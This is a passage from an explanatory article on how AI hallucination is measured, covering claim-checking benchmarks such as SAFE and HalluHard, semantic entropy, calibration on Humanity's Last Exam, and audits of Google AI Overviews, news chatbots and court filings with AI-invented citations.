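| Checker based on LLaMA, with an added word-probability test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| Checker based on ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

Both versions still ranked the three systems in the right order. But a checker can get the total right while mislabeling many claims, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If 60 of 100 claims are supported, a checker that wrongly rejects 15 of those and wrongly accepts 15 of the other 40 will still report 60%, with 30 labels wrong. ChatGPT was the more accurate of the two on individual claims, but most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported ones, which inflated the total.

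LongFact's checker, SAFE, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE rewrites each claim to stand alone, checks its relevance, writes a search query, runs the search and gives a verdict. This takes a lot of work when an answer contains hundreds of claims. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced annotators on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of 100 disagreements that the researchers sampled. If that sample is typical, the annotators were wrong on about 21% of all claims and SAFE on about 7%, plus any mistakes they shared. Agreement with annotators is therefore a weak test of a checker when the annotators are often wrong.

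The choice of evidence also affects the two labels differently. When *FactAlign* replaced Google Search with Wikipedia, its count of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its count of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82. The paper describes this effect as small, but the count of unsupported claims is the one that matters for measuring errors.

### HalluHard

By 2025, good models made few errors on LongFact. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, cite an error rate of about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, even without web search. They also point out that SAFE uses only the snippets on a search results page, so it can miss evidence deep inside a document.

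Their own test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question as the user, so every conversation has three answers. Except in programming conversations, the prompt requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim.

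The citations matter because the judge, a pipeline built around GPT-5-mini, tries to read the full source, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as cited and supports everything the claim attributes to it. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For example, a model might correctly cite the SimpleQA paper but state that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails the second check.

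For the three subjects with citations, the hallucination rate is

$$H=\frac{\text{claims that fail either check}}{\text{claims extracted and verifiable}}$$

The judge checks up to five randomly chosen claims per answer, which Fan and colleagues say keeps models comparable when they write different amounts. Saying little is still an advantage, because a model that makes only five safe claims will score higher than one that adds twenty riskier ones.

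Programming answers are scored as a whole rather than claim by claim, and an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one invented package, installation command or function. The published average gives the share of hallucinated programming answers the same weight as each of the three shares of hallucinated claims, so an average of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of all claims were wrong.

The rate also counts true statements as hallucinations if they go slightly beyond their source. Small errors can count too, and the judge once rejected a reference because the model gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. This strictness makes sense for a legal brief, where a reader must be able to rely on the citation, but a reader who only wants to know whether the statements are true should expect a lower error rate.

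To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labeling about 120 claims from ten answers. The first row below compares the students with each other, and the other rows compare automatic judges with the labels the students agreed on.

| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Student and student | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
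| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

With so few claims, the 87.9% has a margin of error of about six points, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain. In half of the cases where HalluHard's judge correctly assessed support and SAFE didn't, SAFE had too little text to judge the claim. For instance, it rejected a claim about particle physics because the snippets described a review article only in general terms, while the full article confirmed the claim. Most other disagreements were about how literally a source must support a claim, and the students also disagreed about this. For legal cases, a person who reviewed 100 decisions by HalluHard's judge agreed with 94% on whether the source existed and 86% on whether it supported the claim. A rate measured with this judge could be off by several points in either direction unless researchers correct for its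 mistakes.

### With and without web search

Fan and colleagues tested two models both ways. Each cell gives the hallucination rate without search, then with it:

| | GPT-5.2, with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
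| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search lowered both averages considerably but raised the rate in two cells. The rate rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2's legal answers, where the margin of error on the difference is at least three points, and by 3.3 points for Opus's programs, where the margin is about five. Both increases could therefore be due to chance. They are weak evidence that search makes either model worse at anything, though they suggest that it helped little in those two areas.

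On research papers, search mostly solved the problem of invented references. The share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and Opus's fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, the cited source did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus's. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they cited papers they had not read in full. Opus cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably explains part of the gap between their rates of unsupported claims.

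Readers may disagree about whether the rate with search or the rate without it matters more. One argument for the rate with search is that many assistants can search, and citing exact pages from memory is an artificial task. But many programs use models without search, and only the rates without it allow a comparison of all the models in the study. HalluHard's judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search. Rates with search also depend on the search tool, not only on the model. For a law firm, the more relevant rate is the one that matches its own software, though the study's questions are harder than most that the firm will ask. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

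In the three subjects with citations, later answers in a conversation had higher rates than earlier ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers about research papers reappeared later, depending on the model. Some errors therefore persist, but the rates may have risen simply because the follow-up questions were harder. In programming, rates fell over the conversation, apparently because the tasks became narrower.

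More reasoning didn't steadily reduce errors either. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. The model also cited more distinct sources as its reasoning increased, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

### Answers that must follow a document

When a model summarizes a report or answers questions about a contract, the checker can use the supplied document as its only evidence. This avoids the search for sources, but it changes what an error means. Suppose the document is an obituary of Ada Brennick that gives the wrong year of death and doesn't mention her birthplace:

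| Claim in the summary | Does the obituary support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | Yes | Yes |
| She died in 1950 | Yes | No, she died in 1951 |
| She was born in Dundee | No | Yes |
| She studied in Glasgow | No | No, she studied in Edinburgh |

Of the four claims, one is both true and supported by the obituary, and one is neither. The obituary gives the wrong year of death, so a test against it would accept that claim even though it is false. The test would also reject the correct birthplace, because the obituary doesn't mention it. Fan and colleagues object that such tests partly measure whether a model follows an instruction to use only the document. A model that adds the birthplace, Dundee, from memory hasn't followed that instruction, but it hasn't made anything up.

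Google's FACTS Grounding tests this kind of faithfulness. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-generated summary for journalists, gives scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These are percentages of responses, not claims, because FACTS Grounding accepts or rejects each response as a whole. A model that writes 12 claims per response, each with an independent 97% chance of being faithful, would also score about 69%.

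According to the same summary, even the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time. That figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro's overall score of 68.8%, the average of four tests: FACTS Grounding and sets of questions answered from memory, answered with search, and about images. Without the image test, on which the model scored 46.1%, the average would be more than seven points higher. Declining to answer also lowers accuracy on the memory questions, so the missing third isn't all false statements.

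Faithful falsehoods also occur in practice. In one of the biographies that Min and colleagues checked, PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had won its director various debut awards. Wikipedia's text contained the same claim, but a table in Wikipedia listed only one such award, and the news article cited for the sentence didn't support it. Researchers have also checked Google's AI Overviews claim by claim. Products like this, which summarize web pages, can pass on such errors without adding any of their own.

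## Repeated answers and stated confidence

Most of the tests described so far mark one answer per question. An error rate of 3% on such a test could mean that the model has a 3% chance of getting any question wrong, or that it always gets the same 3% wrong. Asking every question several times shows which is closer to the truth. Repetition can also help a user who has no answer key, because a model that gives a different date for the same event each time is probably guessing. Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation, but the number it gives is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

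### Random errors and fixed errors

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions ten times, and each is right 97% of the time. The first model's errors occur at random, so its chance of answering a given question correctly all ten times is $0.97^{10}\approx0.74$. The second model always gets the same 30 questions wrong and the rest right.

| | Random errors | Errors fixed to 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
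| Wrong answers out of 10,000 | about 300 | 300 |
| Questions right all ten times | about 737 | 970 |
| Questions wrong at least once | about 263 | 30 |
| Questions wrong all ten times | 0 | 30 |

Taking the most common of the ten answers would remove nearly all of the first model's errors and none of the second's. But the second model is easier to test, because if it answers a question correctly once, it will do so again.

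### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (November 2026) measured both kinds of error using tasks that are easy for people but that at least one model had failed, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a task only if at least three of four people solved it without tools. They also wrote close variants of each task by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The final set has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

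Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers were right, the estimated chance that four tries would all be right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A single wrong answer in six lowers this to 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. The table shows the averages for four of the models:

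| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of families. Much of this drop comes from requiring every answer to be right. A model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of families if its errors were random. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, scattered across the families, the figure would be $0.97^4$, or 89%. The observed 86% is much closer to 89%, so the leading models' errors cluster on a small number of questions,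 though the models get some of these right on some tries. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

Astra and Sol are almost equally accurate on one try but differ when questions are repeated. Astra's results barely change, so trying again hardly helps. Compared with Astra, Sol solves slightly more questions at least once and slightly fewer every time. The margins of error are one to two points for single questions and about five for families, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

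A model that answered one question correctly could still fail a near copy of it. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail the same question, so asking a second model is not always an independent check. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined.

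These results provide little evidence about invented names and dates, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the share of families with all 16 answers right from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

The percentages also don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had failed. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original versions of the tasks, less often than the best models. They did not repeat the tasks or try the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

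### Detecting errors by disagreement

SelfCheckGPT, a method that Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, looks for errors without consulting an outside source. It samples several passages independently and checks whether their facts agree (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026). If a model writes the biography of the invented botanist Ada Brennick five times and mentions a gold medal in only one version, the medal is suspect.

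*SelfCheck-Eval*, a 2026 paper, describes a later system that includes a simple version of this check based on word counts. It pools the answer under test with the other samples and estimates the probability of each token $t$ as

$$\hat p(t)=\frac{\text{count}(t)+1}{\text{total tokens}+\text{different tokens}}$$

Suppose the pool consists of five texts containing 100 tokens, 40 of them distinct. A date that appears once in every text gets a probability of 6/140, or 4.3%. A date that appears only once, in the answer being tested, gets 2/140, or 1.4%, so it looks more suspicious. The system also adds together the probabilities of words with very similar meanings.

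Counting words or comparing exact wordings can mistake a change of phrasing for a change of mind. "Dundee" and "She was born in Dundee" are the same answer to a question about someone's birthplace. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure disagreement between meanings. Their method samples several answers and uses a language model to judge which ones imply each other. Answers that do so go into the same group. In the simplest version, if $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

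$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and highest when they all differ. Here are three invented results, each based on ten answers:

| Question | Answers grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Einstein born? | Ulm 10 | 0 |
| Where was Ada Brennick born? | Dundee 5, Glasgow 3, Perth 2 | 1.03 |
| What happens if you smash a mirror? | Seven years of bad luck 10 | 0 |

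For the second question, the entropy is $-(0.5\ln0.5+0.3\ln0.3+0.2\ln0.2)\approx1.03$. A program could decline to answer whenever the entropy is above some limit, such as 0.5. An open-source model gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which would have an entropy of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, the highest possible with three answers.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than the probabilities of individual tokens did, in both short and long answers. Declining to answer uncertain questions also raised accuracy on the rest. The method needs no extra training but requires several answers to each question.

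The third row of the table shows the method's main weakness. The superstition gets the same score as Einstein's birthplace because the model repeats it every time. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations", their term for arbitrary errors. Terven and colleagues warn that methods based on agreement can miss consistent errors.

How much this matters depends on why the model errs. Guesses at a birthday that was missing from the training text should differ between samples, but a common misconception will produce much the same answer each time. The errors that Guo and Li predict from limited memory may also repeat across samples.

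Repeated errors seem to be common. When Kalai and colleagues ran a two-answer check on SimpleQA, about a third of GPT-5's errors and two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's passed it. But a model that fails a question six times out of six, as in Humanity's First Exam, may still give differing answers. If it counts five mugs, then six, then seven, all three answers can be wrong and the entropy will be high.

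High entropy doesn't prove an error. Ten answers to "Name a play by Shakespeare" could all differ and all be right. The temperature also has to be above zero, or the samples will be nearly identical whether or not the model can answer correctly.

### Stated confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and calculating the share of answers that agree. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that such measures were better calibrated on SimpleQA than the confidence models stated, but would take 100 times as much computing on difficult reasoning questions. Researchers therefore often just ask the model to write a percentage next to its answer.

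If the percentages are well calibrated, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. To measure how far a model departs from this, researchers sort its answers into groups with similar stated confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

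Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average stated confidence. Take 100 invented answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is $0.5\times20+0.3\times10+0.2\times10=15$ points. The gap between the average confidence, 67%, and the overall accuracy, 56%, is only 11 points, because the model's underconfidence in the last row partly cancels its overconfidence in the others.

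A common variant squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root of the average. This root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error gives large gaps more weight. For the same answers it is $\sqrt{0.5\times400+0.3\times100+0.2\times100}$, or about 15.8 points.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration results come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, science, the humanities and other fields. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions. The organizers accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. They asked each tested model for an answer and a confidence from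 0% to 100%.

The first four rows below come from that paper. The others come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in late 2026, except for the name Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which comes from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, at release | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1, at release | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1, at release, text questions only | 8.5% | 73 |
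| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| Most accurate model on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 |
| Model with the lowest calibration error | 46.5% | 20 |

Accuracy and calibration error have both improved greatly, but not always together. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the model in the last row are almost equally accurate, yet their calibration errors are 51 and 20, respectively.

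A lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34, far below o1's 83. But when Han and colleagues replaced o3's stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100, the error was 36, not significantly different. Because o3 was right only about 20% of the time, stating lower numbers was enough to reduce its calibration error. A model with 20% accuracy could achieve a calibration error of 0 by stating 20% every time, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which answers to trust.

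*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, and most of all on hard tests. On easy tests they were substantially underconfident.

Han and colleagues saw this contrast on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems. The model o1 stated 100% confidence in nearly every answer and was right 96% of the time, so its calibration error was only 4. Another model, o3, was right 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of 84%, and its calibration error was 24. When the researchers also asked o3 to explain its confidence, it gave no explanation, but its calibration error fell to 9. A calibration figure therefore applies only to the test and prompt used to measure it.

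Keeping only questions that models fail can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model is 60% sure of each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. If researchers keep only the 400 it got wrong, its confidence will be 60% and its accuracy 0%, a calibration error of 60 points. A model with a large calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam therefore may not have one on unfiltered questions.

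### Why calibration error is not a hallucination rate

Scale Labs describes the combination of high calibration error and low accuracy at the exam's release as "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination" in all the models tested. Kalai and colleagues accept that calibration error may loosely indicate hallucination, but they reject it as a measure of hallucination. They give two extreme cases:

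| Imagined model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Hallucinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% | 0 | Always |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 100 | Never |

The second case is hard to dispute. Whether the first is a hallucination depends on the definition. Yona and colleagues would not count an error that comes with a clear warning, and 0% confidence is a very clear warning. Kalai and colleagues reply that withholding such an answer is often better, since some users ignore low confidence. Most users also never ask for a percentage, so the answer they see may carry no warning.

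The original inference was still reasonable for some models. On Humanity's Last Exam, o1 was right 8% of the time and stated an average confidence of 93%. With an average that high, at most about 15% of its answers can have had a stated confidence below 50%. Since only 8% were right, more than three quarters of its answers must have been wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 50%. This conclusion requires both the accuracy and the average confidence, not just the calibration error.

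Confidence is useful for deciding which answers to show a user only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Terven and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. After the model answered a question, they gave it its own answer and compared the scores it assigned to "True" and "False" as the next token. They used 500 other questions to convert the difference between the scores into a probability that the answer was right, and showed the answer only if that probability was above a threshold of 65% or 85%.

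Averaged over both thresholds, this filter let through answers to 20.2% of the questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. A separate selector, trained on 8,000 of the model's answers marked right or wrong, let through answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Answers counted as right only if they exactly matched a listed answer, so some of those marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently.

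The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, where Terven and colleagues used it without adjustment. It still beat the simple filter, but refusing every question would have scored higher under a scoring rule that penalized errors according to the threshold.

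## Audits of AI systems in public use

Someone who types a question into Google may get an answer from a language model that searches the web first, and Google can change that model at any time. Testing a model on its own with a fixed set of questions is therefore a poor way to estimate how often such a product is wrong. Auditors instead question the product much as its users do, save the answers and check them. They often check whether a linked page supports an answer rather than whether the answer is true.

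### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries written by Google's Gemini model that appear above the ordinary search results and link to web pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, audited them from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Each day they collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States and ran them in an automated browser with no search history. The 55,393 searches included 32,608 distinct queries. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

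A model from another company, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 claims. It then compared each claim with the text of the pages that the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Vague | The cited pages support it in less specific terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. |
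| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source describes a flyby) |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one source has 2023) |

The last three labels together cover the 11.0% of claims that the cited pages did not support, which is the study's main result. Unsupported claims can still be true. Nearly two thirds of them were omitted claims, such as the one that AXS sells Coachella tickets, which may well be true even though none of the cited pages mentions it. The researchers compared claims only with the cited pages, so they did not measure how many were false. Some supported claims may also be false, because a cited page can be wrong.

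Even as a measure of support, 11.0% is probably too high. The researchers did not read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the links. Of the omitted and incorrect claims, 5,658 came from overviews with at least one such link. If those pages supported every one of these claims, the unsupported share would be

$$\frac{10{,}816-5{,}658}{98{,}020}\approx 5.3\%$$

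This assumption is very generous, because it also excuses claims that another cited page contradicts. Live data caused a second problem. Only 48% of claims in the "Climate" category had support, mainly because the overviews gave current temperatures and forecasts, and the crawler often read the weather pages hours or days later, when the numbers had changed.

Mistakes by Grok, the checker, could instead mean that the true figure is higher. Two annotators reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label. They agreed with all 60 unfavorable verdicts and 38 of the 40 favorable ones, and judged the other two too favorable. Forty verdicts are a small sample of the 87,204 claims that Grok accepted. If 2% of the accepted claims lacked support, the unsupported share would rise from 11.0% to 12.8%. Grok also missed about one fact in six when it split the overviews into claims, so those facts went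 unchecked.

The same data can produce very different headlines:

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Claims that a cited page contradicts | 2.7% |
| Claims that the cited pages don't support | 11.0% |
| Overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 58.1% |
| Overviews with support for fewer than half of their claims | 2.7% |
| Searches that produced an overview with at least one unsupported claim | 7.9% |

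The overviews averaged about 13 claims each. If unsupported claims were distributed at random, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one. Only 58.1% did, so unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews.

All these rates are for trending American searches, roughly half of which were about sport. Only 278 of the 55,393 searches were about health. Support was highest for health searches, at 94.8%, but this figure comes from 74 overviews.

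### Two more audits of the same product

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations, and averaged 44 words. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. A small model called HallOumi checked whether the cited pages supported each statement that had a citation. After correcting for HallOumi's mistakes, the researchers estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of these statements. In the Overviews, 20.8% of statements asserted a fact without citing any page.

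One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

HealthBench also includes physician-written lists of what a good answer to each question should and should not contain. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these lists. In an earlier check, its grades had agreed with physicians' grades slightly better than physicians' grades agreed with each other. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness. An overview that leaves out a warning loses points, but the omission is not a hallucination. More worryingly, when physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained such a claim.

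Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its citations supported it. Auditing citations therefore can't replace checking whether the overviews are accurate.

Oumi tested whether Google's AI Overviews were correct and whether their sources supported them. It ran SimpleQA's questions through Google Search, compared the overviews with the answer key, and used its own tool, HallOumi, to check their claims against the sources. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews that Oumi could assess, about 91% contained the correct answer. But only 39% were both correct and fully supported, because an overview failed if even one of its additional claims lacked support. Of the individual claims, 67% had support, though that figure may be too low. In a study by Agnoli and colleagues, people rechecked 100 of HallOumi's verdicts and disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those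 they found support that HallOumi had missed.

The Decoder reports that a Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes", and the company objected that it did not reflect what people search for. The objection is fair about the error rate. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so multiplying Oumi's 9% by the number of Google searches would not give a sound estimate of how many wrong answers people see. The errors themselves are still real. When asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism website but misread it and named the wrong river.

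Developers could settle much of this themselves, because they hold the logs of real questions and can draw a random sample from them, which no outside auditor can do. TechSpot cites a much less informative figure from Google's internal testing, that Gemini 3 hallucinates 28% of the time when it works without Google Search. The figure does not apply to AI Overviews, which use search, and "of the time" leaves the denominator unclear. To make such a figure useful, a developer would need to state the denominator, how the questions were sampled, and whether people or a model graded the answers.

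### News and public information

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, describes an audit in which staff at the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

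Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Marking such an answer simply correct or incorrect doesn't work well, because it can be right in Leeds and wrong in Glasgow.

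Daily repetition can reveal answers that change from one day to the next, but it adds little information about other questions. Suppose an auditor asks $n$ questions $m$ times each, and the marks for repeated answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$. For estimating a general error rate, the answers are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

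Asking each chatbot the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks gives 1,540 answers per chatbot. If the correlation $\rho$ between answers to the same question is 0.5, those 1,540 answers give about as much information as 43 answers to separate questions.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test of four AI assistants by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The test involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in multiple languages. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of the assistants the same 30 questions and requested that they use its own reporting where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorializing (adding opinions that the source doesn't contain).

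| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The closest figure to a rate of false answers is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems, which include misquotations. The 45% figure also counts answers with other problems. Sourcing problems were the most common, and an answer could fail on sourcing just by providing no links. The assistants were almost equal on accuracy, at 18% to 22%, so Gemini's poor overall result came mostly from its handling of sources. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions broadcasters had added, so counting or excluding refusals makes almost no difference to these rates.

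Outdated information was a common cause of error here too. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini wrongly replied that none had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film.

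The rate of significant issues varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The judges also had to use their own judgment about what counted as significant, and they had a stake in the result because their employers want more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

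The EBU and BBC could compare the BBC's results with those of a similar test it had run six months earlier. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. If the answers are independent, the margin of error on this 14-point drop is about eight points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but the margin of error on that drop is about seven points, so it could be due to chance. The questions were not all the same, and the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some assistants. If the paid versions were better, the switch makes the improvement more impressive.

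The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's July article *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure. By then the figure was more than a year out of date, since the test had used ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash.

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described an experiment by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

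The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). GovTech reports error rates of 37% for Perplexity, 67% for ChatGPT Search and 94% for Grok 3. The models behind these tools are more than a year and a half old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The task was also unusual, because few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from.

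Some of the publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers, so a tool could fail because it had no access to the article. The tools should have declined to answer in those cases, but they rarely did. In discussing its own audit of six chatbots on BBC news, Stanford HAI points out that companies that respect the BBC's restrictions will cite the BBC less, no matter how good their search is.

### Court filings with invented citations

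Lawyers and people who represent themselves have filed court documents that cite cases invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public register of court decisions about such filings. One entry, from a federal court in Maryland in January 2026, describes a lawyer's filing with one fabricated case, one fabricated exhibit and four misrepresented exhibits. The entry lists the AI tool only as "Implied".

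The register has grown quickly. It had 121 cases when beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* described it. By late December 2025 it had 712, about 90% of them decided that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill reports 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The register has therefore gained an average of about five entries a day since December.

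These entries are good evidence of harm. Each one is a case in which a court had to deal with invented material, and many judges complain about the time it takes. But the register has no denominator, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI or how many of those were free of inventions. The number of recorded cases is roughly a product of five quantities:

$$R = F\times u\times e\times m\times d$$

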